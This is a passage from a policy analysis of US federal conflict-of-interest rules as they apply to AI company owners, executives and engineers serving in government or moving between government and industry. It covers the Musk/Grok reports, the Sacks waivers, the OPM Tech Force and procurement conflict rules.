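Her second assignment is to help draft a rule on safety tests for developers of the most powerful models. For general matters like this, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together, so she can work on the rule with her $20,000 holding. If she also held $18,000 and $17,000 in two other listed developers, she would be within the limit for each company but $5,000 over the combined limit, and could not work on the rule. If the department asked her to advise on a strategy for AI across the whole economy, § 208 would probably not apply, even if she held $20 million in shares.

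The rules are therefore strictest for the narrowest decisions. That makes sense in an industry with thousands of firms, where no single firm gains much from a general rule. But only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, and a testing rule could cost or save one of them far more than a chatbot contract is worth. The regulations address this problem for academics on leave from a university, who cannot help design a grant programme that only two or three universities, including their own, are likely to win, but the shareholding exemption has no such condition.

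### Special government employees

A special government employee is someone appointed to temporary duties, full-time or occasional, for no more than 130 days in any 365. The category lets agencies use experts who would not give up their jobs. Section 208 applies to these employees, but they may keep the kind of outside salary that § 209 bars most officials from receiving. Those who serve unpaid normally report their finances on a confidential form, which agency ethics officials read but journalists and competitors cannot see.

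The day limit is hard to check from outside. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, a day counts if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial work. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025) to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, his 130th day would have been 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. His investment firm said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did the government job, but neither published a tally.

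### Musk, xAI and Grok

Musk was a special government employee until he left at the end of May 2025. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, said in *Musk’s DOGE sets up conflict-of-interest clash for billionaire* (Korte, 2025) that conflict-of-interest laws applied to Musk whether or not he was paid. However, the order that created DOGE spared him from public disclosure and left enforcement to the administration he served. It also narrowed DOGE's formal mission to federal technology. That removed some conflicts involving his rocket and car companies, but it put him in charge of a market in which his AI company wanted to sell.

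Musk judged his own conflicts of interest. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in February 2025 that he would excuse himself if he came across one. Recusal normally starts with the employee too, since under the regulations people who set their own assignments are responsible for keeping themselves out of matters where they have a conflict. But most employees have a supervisor who knows what they are working on, and few have business interests as extensive as Musk's, whose six companies deal with agencies across the government.

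Reports that DOGE was using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began early in 2025. In April, a source told Reuters that DOGE had "heavily" deployed it, though Reuters could not establish how (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say*, 2025). More than forty House members then asked the White House budget office whether Grok had gone through federal procurement. Their letter (Office of Representative Beyer, 2025) cited a report that a DOGE staff member who also worked for SpaceX had built a Grok-based assistant for his colleagues and hosted it on his own website. It also noted that another DOGE chatbot ran on models from Anthropic and Meta.

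The most serious account is Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, published on 23 May 2025. Three people said that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data, and one of them said that the team had a customised version. The other two said that DOGE staff had spent two months telling Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, which the department had not approved, and that the government would have to pay for official access. A department spokesperson said, "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products," but did not answer further questions. Musk, xAI and the White House did not comment. Reuters could not find out what data had gone into Grok, whether anyone at the department had followed the instruction or what the government would have paid.

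Richard Painter, who was ethics counsel to President George W. Bush, told Reuters that Musk could have broken § 208 if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If staff promoted it on their own, perhaps to please him, that would look like self-dealing, Painter said, but "we can't prosecute it". However, the regulations count direct and active supervision of a subordinate as personal participation, so Musk could be liable without having spoken to anyone at Homeland Security if he was directing the people who did. Running DOGE would not be enough by itself, and Reuters did not report any act by Musk himself.

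The other elements look easier to prove. Licensing a named company's product is a particular matter, payment would have benefited xAI directly, and Musk knew he owned xAI. A case based on DOGE's own use of Grok would be weaker if xAI supplied it free, because a prosecutor would have to argue that xAI had a real prospect of gaining from the data or later sales. A valid waiver covering xAI would defeat the charge.

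Staff who worked for Musk's other companies would be harder still to prosecute. Section 208 treats an employer's interest as the employee's own, but SpaceX and xAI were separate companies in 2025. A SpaceX employee who promoted Grok helped Musk but not necessarily SpaceX. He probably had no financial interest in the legal sense unless he held xAI shares, worked there, or was negotiating a job there.

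### The Sacks waivers

When Trump chose Sacks in December 2024, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that he would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings. In March 2025 the White House instead gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Sacks remained a general partner of Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded, having made staying on a condition of taking the job.

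Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. He could therefore work on rules for the industry, but the waiver did not cover a contract or investigation involving one company. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the White House's reasoning in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold over $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and his remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up under 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House accepted that he could affect the value of these stakes but judged them too small to affect his integrity.

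Ethics rules allow a holding to be compared with an official's total wealth, but this lets rich officials keep very large holdings. Sacks's total wealth is not public. If it were $500 million, 3.8% of it would be $19 million, which is 760 times what an ordinary official may hold in one company affected by a general rule.

The AI waiver depended more on how the White House classified companies. Sacks was selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and the White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of the holdings that could raise a conflict. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that he still had 449 AI-related investments, directly or through Craft. The waiver listed 11 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, including Palantir and 41 firms with "AI" in their names. The White House reasoned that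 many of the software companies did not yet use AI "in their core business in any material way", though it expected many to do so eventually.

The count of 449 overstates the problem, since a decision on chip exports would have little predictable effect on a small software firm. It matters more that the filings don't give the size of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't tell whether one holding is worth more than the other 448 combined. Craft's 7.8% stake in BitGo, a crypto company, was worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks backed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a steady price of $1, and BitGo advertised that its service suited the new rules. His spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

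Clark, in an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. The cryptocurrency waiver records only that the White House consulted the office and that the decision was for the agency to make. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, and Warren asked whether the office had supported the waiver.

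Sacks left the post in March 2026, fourteen months after the inauguration, saying he had reached the 130-day limit (McDonald, 2026, *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role*). He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Special government employees on such a council can get a waiver under the easier test.

### The Federal Reserve's AI panel

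A dispute in 2026 concerned advisers whom § 208 may not cover. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study the effects of AI. Its three members were the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic's research institute. *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force* (Bracken, 2026) reported that Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected in August to the members' "direct financial ties to the AI industry". They asked that, before the task force made recommendations, the Fed add people who had no such ties and could speak for workers.

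The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, had already told a Senate hearing in July that the panel would only advise, saying "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people." An advisory role would not exempt the members from § 208, which covers advice and recommendations. But the statute applies only if the Fed made them its employees, and even then the subject is probably too broad to count as a particular matter. Under the regulations, the president's economic advisers are not dealing with a particular matter when they recommend policies for growth, and advice on AI and national employment seems much the same.

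Other agencies' outside panels must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and public meetings, but Congress exempted the Federal Reserve. The senators' letter was therefore mainly a request, and a Fed spokesperson said the central bank planned to reply. The senators' complaint about balance has some merit regardless of the law, because AI companies have an interest in how the central bank judges the technology's effect on jobs, and nobody on the panel represented the workers whose jobs could be affected.

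### Why prosecutions are rare, and who is exempt

TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal prosecution data, shows two prosecutions under § 208 in the 2026 fiscal year. The number is low partly for legitimate reasons. Ethics officials settle most conflicts in advance, the Justice Department can take into account that an official followed their advice in good faith, and a waiver removes the offence. The remaining cases are hard to detect when the official's financial form is confidential and the recusal is unwritten, and hard to prove when senior officials can let their staff guess what they want.

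Only the Justice Department can bring these cases, and its leaders serve the president who appointed the official. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could charge conduct from spring 2025 as late as spring 2030, unless the official is pardoned. The public also has less information about prosecutions. The Office of Government Ethics published its annual survey of conflict-of-interest prosecutions in July 2023 and July 2024, but by August 2026 it had listed none for any year after 2023.

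The president and vice-president cannot commit the offence, because the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) exclude them from the terms "officer" and "employee". The Justice Department argued in 1974 that a duty to stand aside could interfere with their constitutional duties, and Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989. The argument is strong for the president, since nobody else can sign a bill or command the armed forces. It is weaker for the vice-president, because a president could give most of a vice-president's executive work to someone else.

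Section 208 covers a president's advisers but not the president, so an AI developer's owner who became president could keep his shares and decide which models the government buys. In July 2025, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in the Oval Office for selling Nvidia's chips to China, and Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended. Trump could not have broken § 208 by doing so, whatever he owned, but Sacks needed an exemption or a waiver to take part if the decision affected one of his holdings.

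## Company staff in government posts and officials who join AI companies

Section 208 limits what an official may work on, however she entered government. Her route determines who pays her, who gives her orders and which other rules apply. Company staff have four main routes into the US government. An engineer can take unpaid leave and become a temporary federal employee through the US Tech Force, a hiring programme that OPM runs. An executive can accept a part-time commission in Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit. A company can lend a worker through an exchange programme and keep paying her. A company can also win a contract with an agency and send its engineers to work in that agency's offices.

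| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force leave | The agency, while company shares keep arriving | The agency | The ordinary rules for federal employees |
| Detachment 201 | The Army for days served, the company the rest of the year | The Army | Mostly the lighter rules for special government employees |
| Pentagon exchange | The company | The host office | Federal conflict-of-interest laws, plus limits on what the worker may see |
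| Contractor's engineer on site | The company | The company | Mainly the contract, since § 208 generally doesn't apply |

Engineers who work for a contractor have the fewest personal obligations. Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez (2025), two Democrats in Congress, wrote to the head of the data company Palantir about press reports that its employees were working inside the Internal Revenue Service on a single searchable database of taxpayer records. Palantir has denied building such a database. If the reports were right, § 208 did not bar those employees from advising the tax agency to buy more Palantir software.

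### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for terms of up to two years. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of the government that year. Most recruits are software engineers and data scientists early in their careers. Agencies hire them at salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* adds that agency leaders choose the projects and the teams report directly to agency heads or people they designate.

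Most of the ethical questions concern a smaller group, the engineering managers who take leave from partner companies to lead the younger recruits and can then return to their old jobs. They do not have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including OpenAI, xAI, Palantir, Google's public-sector arm, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It later added nine more, including Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent. Anthropic is on neither list. According to OPM, partners offer training, help former recruits find private-sector jobs, and nominate employees for government service. A company can therefore choose which employees to nominate, although the agency decides whom to hire.

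By May 2026 Tech Force had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 had started by June. In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said Tech Force had "just about 500 engineers", half its goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

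The number of the 500 who are on leave from companies is not public, and Kupor did not break down his November figure. In March 2026 an OPM spokesperson spoke of recruiting more than 100 managers. In May Kupor said that three or four were in the process of joining. By June the first had recently started, at OPM itself, and FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* described the expected total as "a small number". To check whether these managers stay out of their employers' business, outsiders would need a list of names, employers and agencies, but OPM has given only a total.

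### Outside pay and the Justice Department's opinion

Section 209 of title 18 bars executive-branch employees from receiving salary, or any addition to salary, as compensation for their government service from anyone but the United States. Both the payer and the recipient commit an offence. Congress wanted to prevent officials from having divided loyalties.

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that vest, or are handed over, in stages while the employee stays with the company. Suppose a manager received units worth $600,000 in December 2024, vesting in equal quarterly instalments of $50,000 over three years. If she spends 2026 working in government on unpaid leave and her units keep vesting, she will receive four instalments from her company, worth $200,000 at the original share price, which is at least as much as the agency pays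 her.

OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether this breaks § 209. The office's answer of 3 March, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), considers a hypothetical "Company A" rather than a real placement. Company A is large and publicly traded, with many kinds of business and customers, including the agency that hires its employee. It awarded the units before anyone discussed government service, and they vest if the employee remains employed, regardless of his performance or the company's. His government job is at grade GS-14, near the top of the ordinary pay scale, on a technology project with no policymaking role. OPM also told the office to assume that he would stay out of any matter affecting Company A.

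OPM accepted that vesting shares are an addition to salary from an outside source. The remaining question was whether they are compensation for government work, which requires an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service. The office uses six factors to look for one:

1. whether the agency and the payer have a substantial relationship;
2. whether the employee can influence the government on the payer's behalf;
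3. whether the payer has expressed an intention to pay for government service;
4. whether the circumstances point to another motive;
5. whether the payer makes the same payments to people outside government;
6. whether it distributes them on a basis unrelated to government service.

Recusal largely addresses the first two factors. The office reasoned that a contract between the company and the agency matters little if the employee cannot be involved in it. The third factor is easy to satisfy, since the company can deny any such intention or not mention the subject.

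The fifth factor depends on the company's leave policy. The best evidence is that the company has given the same leave to people who took other jobs, such as teaching. Medical and parental leave count for less, because the law often requires companies to grant them. The Office of Government Ethics had earlier questioned whether they should count at all, and the Justice Department's lawyers decided that they are somewhat relevant but not decisive. On the sixth factor, government service changed neither the number of shares nor the dates, because the company had fixed both in December 2024.

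On the fourth factor, the office treated the units as a reward for past work and an inducement to stay with the company. It relied on its 1976 advice that a company could count a White House fellowship as a year of service when calculating an employee's future holidays, though it admitted that shares are a "closer question". It also relied on a 2022 opinion that let a Stanford academic keep a subsidised mortgage while on leave for government service.

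The office concluded that vesting generally would not violate § 209, but said a company should make any discretionary award of shares before nominating an employee, so that the award cannot look like payment for entering government. It also warned that granting new units during government service could be unlawful, as could offering health insurance to people on leave for government but not to those on leave for comparable outside work.

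The reasoning about past work is sound but incomplete, because the units vest only while she remains employed and the company can cut off the remaining instalments by dismissing her. An official in that position has a reason to keep her employer happy, even though it is paying her for work she did years ago. The office's answer is recusal, which it had been told to assume.

OPM told the office that the typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced, but an OPM spokesperson then told reporters that the opinion would probably serve mainly the 100-plus managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. Managers have larger share packages and more influence than junior recruits. The description of the work may not hold everywhere either. The Pentagon's track for two-year recruits, War Force, promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale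 impact", according to Tucker (2026), *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*.

### Three placements

In the first invented placement, a large software company with thousands of business customers nominates an engineer, and the Agriculture Department hires her to rebuild the website where farmers apply for loans. The company supplies the department's email under a modest contract, from which she recuses herself, and her project buys nothing from the company. The company awarded her shares two years before the placement, and it has previously given leave to employees who went to teach or work for charities. All six factors favour her, and her case is close to the one the Justice Department had in mind.

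The second manager goes to a 400-person agency that licenses pipelines. Her employer, a mid-sized listed company, wrote the agency's case-management software and receives a third of the agency's technology budget. The office warned that the first factor could be a problem where the agency is small and the contract is a large part of its spending. Whether her pay is lawful now depends on recusal, but nearly every system she might modernise is connected to her employer's software, so recusing herself properly would leave her almost no work. If she doesn't recuse herself, she can influence the agency for the company that is giving her shares, and she breaks § 208 the first time she advises on the software.

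Her paperwork could still fully satisfy the last four factors. The office suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might refuse its employees leave to work there, but it did not think the law required it to if the agency had a proper recusal policy. That view seems too lenient for a small agency, where the people who would have to enforce the policy depend on her employer to keep their systems running.

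In the third placement, a private AI developer with 200 employees gives a researcher a discretionary block of shares in May, nominates her in June and adopts its first leave policy in July. She joins an office that designs safety tests for advanced models. The timing of the award counts against her on the fourth factor. The leave policy covers only federal service, which counts against her on the fifth and sixth. On the second, unless she stays out of the work the office hired her to do, she can shape tests that her employer will have to pass. The company can still satisfy the third by denying any intention to pay her for government service. The payment isn't automatically a crime, and the company might show that it had planned the award long before anyone mentioned a federal post. But neither she nor the company could find much reassurance in the March opinion.

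### Which AI developers fit the opinion

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon fit the description of Company A well. They are large and publicly traded, and they earn a small part of their revenue from federal contracts. Palantir is also large and publicly traded, but it earns a substantial share of its revenue from the US government, which the office said could be problematic.

It is less clear how the opinion applies to OpenAI and xAI, as neither had publicly traded shares when it came out. The office declined to extend its analysis to start-ups, because they have less established policies and may use share awards to save on salaries. OpenAI was already too big to be a start-up in the ordinary sense, but it was not a listed company with many lines of business. The office also assumed that continued employment was the only condition for receiving shares from stock units, but private companies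 often add a second condition, that someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange.

The opinion also leaves out senior executives, whose pay can be much more complicated. It therefore clearly protects ordinary staff of the diversified technology giants, but gives much less protection to staff of companies whose main product is an AI model and none to senior executives at either kind of company.

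An arrangement that complies with § 209 can still create a conflict of interest under § 208. A Google manager on unpaid leave is still Google's employee, so she has a conflict if she helps an agency choose between Google's AI model and a rival's, whether or not her shares are vesting.

### OPM's case and its critics'

Kupor, who worked in venture capital before running OPM, thinks the government has needlessly made people choose between two careers. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) points out that the federal workforce is less than 2% of American workers and that nearly everyone worth recruiting from a technology company has unvested shares. He calls asking recruits to forfeit them "unworkable". He also cites the age of the federal workforce. Half of federal workers are within ten years of retirement age, and 7% are in entry-level jobs, compared with more than 20% in the wider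 workforce (Fortune, 2026). The opinion binds the executive branch, and Kupor plans more programmes that rely on it. Courts could still disagree, and a later administration could withdraw it, but prosecutors would find it hard to charge someone who had followed it.

Critics mostly focus on loyalty. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing existing staff with people who might be beholden to an employer. If the new people are better, she said, they can leave their jobs and work for the government. Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, objected to having someone with AI stock advise on AI, saying "in the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go". He doubted that recusal would work and did not want ethics lawyers to have to "babysit" officials. Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor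 at the University of Michigan, saw value in recruiting technologists but noted that DOGE had caused part of the shortage by driving skilled ones out.

How strongly Painter's objection applies depends on the placement. A manager from Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, could modernise a benefits system with few conflicts of interest. An OpenAI manager could not easily do so if the agency planned to put a chatbot in it, because choosing any supplier, or none, would affect her employer. The Institute for Law & AI notes that ethics officials may have to review such conflicts case by case, and that their conclusions can change as projects do. A manager with no conflict at the start of a project could acquire one if her team decided to add an AI feature.

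Brown's alternative would cost some recruits a great deal of money, and they could still return to the same company, but it would end the employer's continuing hold on them. The hiring figures partly support her position. By May the programme had hired about 200 people, while only three or four managers were about to join, so it could recruit most of its staff without settling this question. OPM would answer that young engineers need experienced managers, and Kupor described their skill in running engineering teams as the "huge benefit" to the government. That is plausible, but the agencies could also hire managers who had resigned from their companies, or promote existing staff.

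### Detachment 201

The Army Reserve's arrangement covers the people the Justice Department left out. In June 2025 the Army directly commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising another AI developer, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army said their unit, formally the Executive Innovation Corps, would make the force "leaner, smarter, and more lethal". It commissioned a second group in June 2026.

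These officers serve only a few hours a year and keep their civilian jobs. A reserve officer on active duty for training generally counts as a special government employee and is therefore exempt from § 209, so a company can keep paying its executive in full regardless of the six factors. Section 208 still applies. The Army said in 2025 that the officers would not share information with their companies or work on projects from which they or their companies could profit.

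That promise is harder for an executive to keep than for an engineer. A chief technology officer who learns at an Army briefing that commanders want a particular kind of planning tool could break the promise just by remembering this when he decides what his company builds next.

A political action committee objected to the commissions in a letter, according to MeriTalk, warning of "a real risk that these individuals may engage in self-dealing" or use non-public information for their employers. It calculated that four technology companies had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and noted that the Pentagon had already awarded more than $1 billion in contracts to Palantir and its subsidiaries. The letter did not identify any act of self-dealing, and it has led to no public finding. The Army may have good reasons for wanting these people, since generals can get advice on software from executives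 who would not take a full-time post at a federal salary. But they could get much of the same advice in meetings, without giving an executive a rank and a place in the chain of command.

### Exchange programmes

The Pentagon's Public-Private Talent Exchange is older than Tech Force and has tighter rules. A company can lend an employee for between three months and two years, or up to four years for critical work, and it continues to pay her salary and benefits. She files a financial disclosure, takes ethics training and signs a statement that she will not work on matters related to her company. According to the Department of Defense's *Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE) Program Questions/Answers* (2021), she cannot supervise defence employees. Tech Force managers are brought in to lead teams. A separate Pentagon exchange for cyber and information technology staff also leaves salaries to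 the lending organisation and normally lasts no more than a year, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Information Technology Exchange Program (CITEP)*.

The section of law behind the talent exchange, as printed in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), treats visiting company staff as Pentagon employees under the conflict-of-interest laws and bars them from trade secrets and other non-public information "of commercial value" to their companies. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) adds that they may not do "inherently governmental" work, which only the government should do, unless the secretary requests it, and that their companies may not recover their salaries through federal contracts. The programme continues, but the Department of War's *Public-Private Talent Exchange* (2026) describes it as "formerly established" in that section of the code, so its terms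 may have changed.

The limit on information would help with the engineer who learned how a tax agency's software fails. Those weaknesses are non-public and commercially valuable to her company, which wants to replace the software, so under the exchange rule the agency should not have shown them to her. The rule would be awkward to apply, because someone has to decide in advance what a company would find valuable, and an engineer can't repair a system without seeing its faults. The agency would often have to give such an engineer a different project, which is probably the right result.

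Congress seems to have imposed these limits because the company pays the visitor. The limits don't cover Tech Force staff, because the agency pays them. But a manager on leave from a company still has her job and shares there, and the information is worth just as much to the company. OPM could ask agencies to apply the same limits to anyone on leave from a company, without waiting for Congress.

OPM also wants to send federal workers to companies. Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force hiring, said in June 2026 that federal workers could learn from time in industry, and that companies in a similar NASA scheme were "super gung-ho" about it. The Pentagon requires employees who join its talent exchange to serve the government afterwards for twice as long as they were away. This protects the government's investment in them, but it also means they return to a long period of official work having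 recently made friends at a supplier.

### Leaving for an AI company

In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization. He had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier, after 18 months in the post. *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that as secretary he had pushed for cheap battlefield drones and for buying commercial software instead of commissioning software specifically for the military. Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

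The main law on officials who leave government for company jobs, 18 U.S.C. § 207, restricts whom a former official may contact on a new employer's behalf, but doesn't stop him from taking the job. Three of its bans are relevant here.

The first permanently bars Driscoll from contacting federal officials to influence them on a particular matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if he took part in it personally and substantially while in office. If he helped to negotiate an Army agreement with OpenAI, for example, he can never lobby federal officials for OpenAI about that agreement. The ban doesn't cover his campaign for commercial software, which OpenAI sells, because a general policy has no specific parties.

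The second ban lasts two years and covers specific matters that were pending under his official responsibility in his last year, whether or not he knew about them. Because he ran the Army, this includes nearly every Army contract of that period. The third applies to senior officials. For one year, until about September 2027, he may not contact his former department to seek official action on any matter for someone else. Because he held a senior presidential appointment, this ban seems to cover the whole Pentagon, not only the Army. In 2017 Congress added a lobbying ban of up to two years for the most senior former defence officials, which also covers some behind-the-scenes preparation.

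OpenAI described a role that largely avoids these bans. Driscoll will work with the company's leaders and with governments, industry and allied institutions, and will help its staff "understand the operational needs of global national security institutions". Section 207 mostly allows him to tell colleagues what the Army needs, how it makes decisions and which arguments persuade its leaders, as long as someone else contacts the Army. He still can't share classified information or bidders' secrets, but he can use his general knowledge of how the Army works, which is probably most of what an employer would want from him.

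Driscoll's work with allies comes closer to a different part of § 207, which bars a former senior official for a year from advising a foreign government with the intention of influencing a US agency's decision. He could help a European defence ministry plan its use of ChatGPT, but not help it persuade the US government to approve a sale. Nobody has reported that Driscoll broke any of these rules, and he has said publicly that he joined to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

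The period before an official leaves is more worrying, because someone who hopes for a job with a supplier may treat it leniently. But § 208 applies only once the two sides have begun to negotiate or have an arrangement, as in the Boeing hiring scandal of the early 2000s, when a Pentagon procurement official discussed a job with the company while handling its business. A two-month gap doesn't show when Driscoll's talks with OpenAI began. A longer waiting period before such officials could join a supplier would weaken the incentive for leniency, but it would also discourage people with useful skills from serving, which is the problem OPM is trying to solve.

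Temporary and junior staff face much weaker exit rules. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies to senior officials, and it exempts special government employees who serve fewer than 60 days in a year. Senator Warren raised this gap in a complaint about Pentagon advisers, reported by Common Dreams. Detachment 201's officers serve fewer than 60 days, and a lieutenant colonel would not count as a senior official anyway. A Tech Force manager at grade GS-14 would not count either, so she can return to her company and contact her old agency the next day, provided she avoids the specific matters she dealt with.

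Congress has already written a better rule for people who return to their companies. When it created an exchange programme for information technology staff in 2002, it added a clause to § 207 covering anyone a company lent to an agency under the programme. For a year after the assignment, that person could not represent anyone in connection with a contract with the agency, or help or advise anyone who did. The clause covers help behind the scenes, so it would stop the engineer from coaching her company's bid team on the tax agency's software, but it doesn't apply to Tech Force staff, because they join as the agency's own employees.

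## Conflicts of interest of the company itself

A company can have a conflict of interest even when none of its employees does. Suppose one division of an AI developer advises an agency on which chatbot to buy, while another division sells one. Even if the advisers own no shares in the company and have never met its sales staff, their employer gains if they recommend its product. Section 208 generally wouldn't apply to the advisers even if they did own shares, because they work for a contractor.

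In American procurement law, a company has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or interests give it an unfair advantage or bias what it does for the government. The main rules are in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases. These rules apply to the company regardless of what its staff own.

### Three kinds of conflict

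The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sorted these conflicts into three kinds in a 1995 decision about military health insurance, and Congress later adopted the same names.

A company has unequal access to information when its government work gives it non-public information that would help it win a contract. Suppose a developer supplies the AI assistant that an agency's purchasing staff use, and its support engineers can read stored conversations to fix faults. If the staff paste rivals' price lists into the assistant, the developer can see the prices even though nobody leaked them. The information can also come from a partner. In *Organizational Conflicts of Interest at the Federal, State, and Local Levels*, Kanzawa and Irvine describe a contractor that switches teams and gives its new partner access to a competitor's earlier proposal.

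GAO doesn't expect agencies to cancel out the ordinary advantages of a company that already holds a contract, such as knowing the agency's habits. A rival would have a better argument that it's unfair for a company to benefit from what the engineer learned about how the tax agency's software fails, because she learned it as an official and not through work her company had won.

A company has a "biased ground rules" conflict when it helps write the requirements for a competition it will enter. For example, a developer drafting an agency's specification for a writing assistant might require it to handle documents of a length that only the developer's own model can process. According to Kanzawa and Irvine, hiring someone who worked on the specification can create the same conflict. A company could therefore have this conflict when a manager returns from the US Tech Force, even if she obeys every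 rule on contacting her old agency.

A company has impaired objectivity when its advice or judgement could affect its other interests, as when McKinsey advised the US drug regulator while also working for opioid makers. The same conflict would arise if an agency used a developer's model to score bids that included the developer's own. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Existing rules do stop a contractor from evaluating its own offer without safeguards, but it is unclear whether a company "evaluates" a bid when officials run its software.

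### Finding and handling a conflict

The contracting officer, who signs the contract for the agency, must look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with significant ones before awarding the contract. The bidder usually knows far more about its own business than the officer does, but the regulation has no standard clause requiring every bidder to disclose its conflicts. Agencies write their own clauses, so disclosure varies. If the officer expects a significant conflict, she must recommend a solution to a senior official in writing before inviting bids.

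The company usually proposes a mitigation plan, which often relies on an information barrier, or firewall, between the staff who do the sensitive work and the staff who prepare bids. A good plan lists who is on each side, gives them separate storage and managers, requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and provides for access logs and prompt reporting of breaches. An AI company's plan should also cover its models. If both teams use an internal assistant that can search the company's documents, it can reveal one team's information to the other without any employee breaking a rule.

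Barriers work best against unequal access, because they stop information from moving. They do little for impaired objectivity, since the advisers still know which company pays them. They are also weak against a principal, who can give orders to people on both sides. An agency can also give the same information to every bidder or move the affected work to an independent company.

The officer can refuse to award a contract if the conflict cannot be avoided or mitigated, but she must first tell the company why and let it respond. The agency head or a senior delegate can also waive the rules in writing if applying them would not serve the government's interest.

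A rival that suspects a conflict can protest to the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. GAO decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest normally freezes the contract until then. The rival needs hard facts, but in a case of unequal access to information it doesn't have to prove that the winner used the information. GAO reviews whether the agency's conclusion was reasonable, so the agency usually wins if its contracting officer investigated carefully. If the agency waives the conflict, GAO checks only whether it followed the waiver procedure.

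A rival's greatest difficulty is finding out what happened. A rule proposed in June 2026 would help a little. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), it would entitle companies that protest to the agency to a redacted copy of the document explaining the award, where independent review of the protest is available.

### Where the rules stand

Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022. The act required the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council to issue new conflict-of-interest rules but set no new standards itself, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). The council had proposed new conflict rules in 2011 and withdrew them in 2021.

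Its new proposal, published in January in the Federal Register (2025), defined the three kinds of conflict and included examples and standard clauses for agencies to use. It would also have let an agency accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. This would have made it easier to hire an AI developer as an adviser when few other companies have the knowledge, but it would also have removed the requirement for a senior official's signature in the cases where a barrier helps least.

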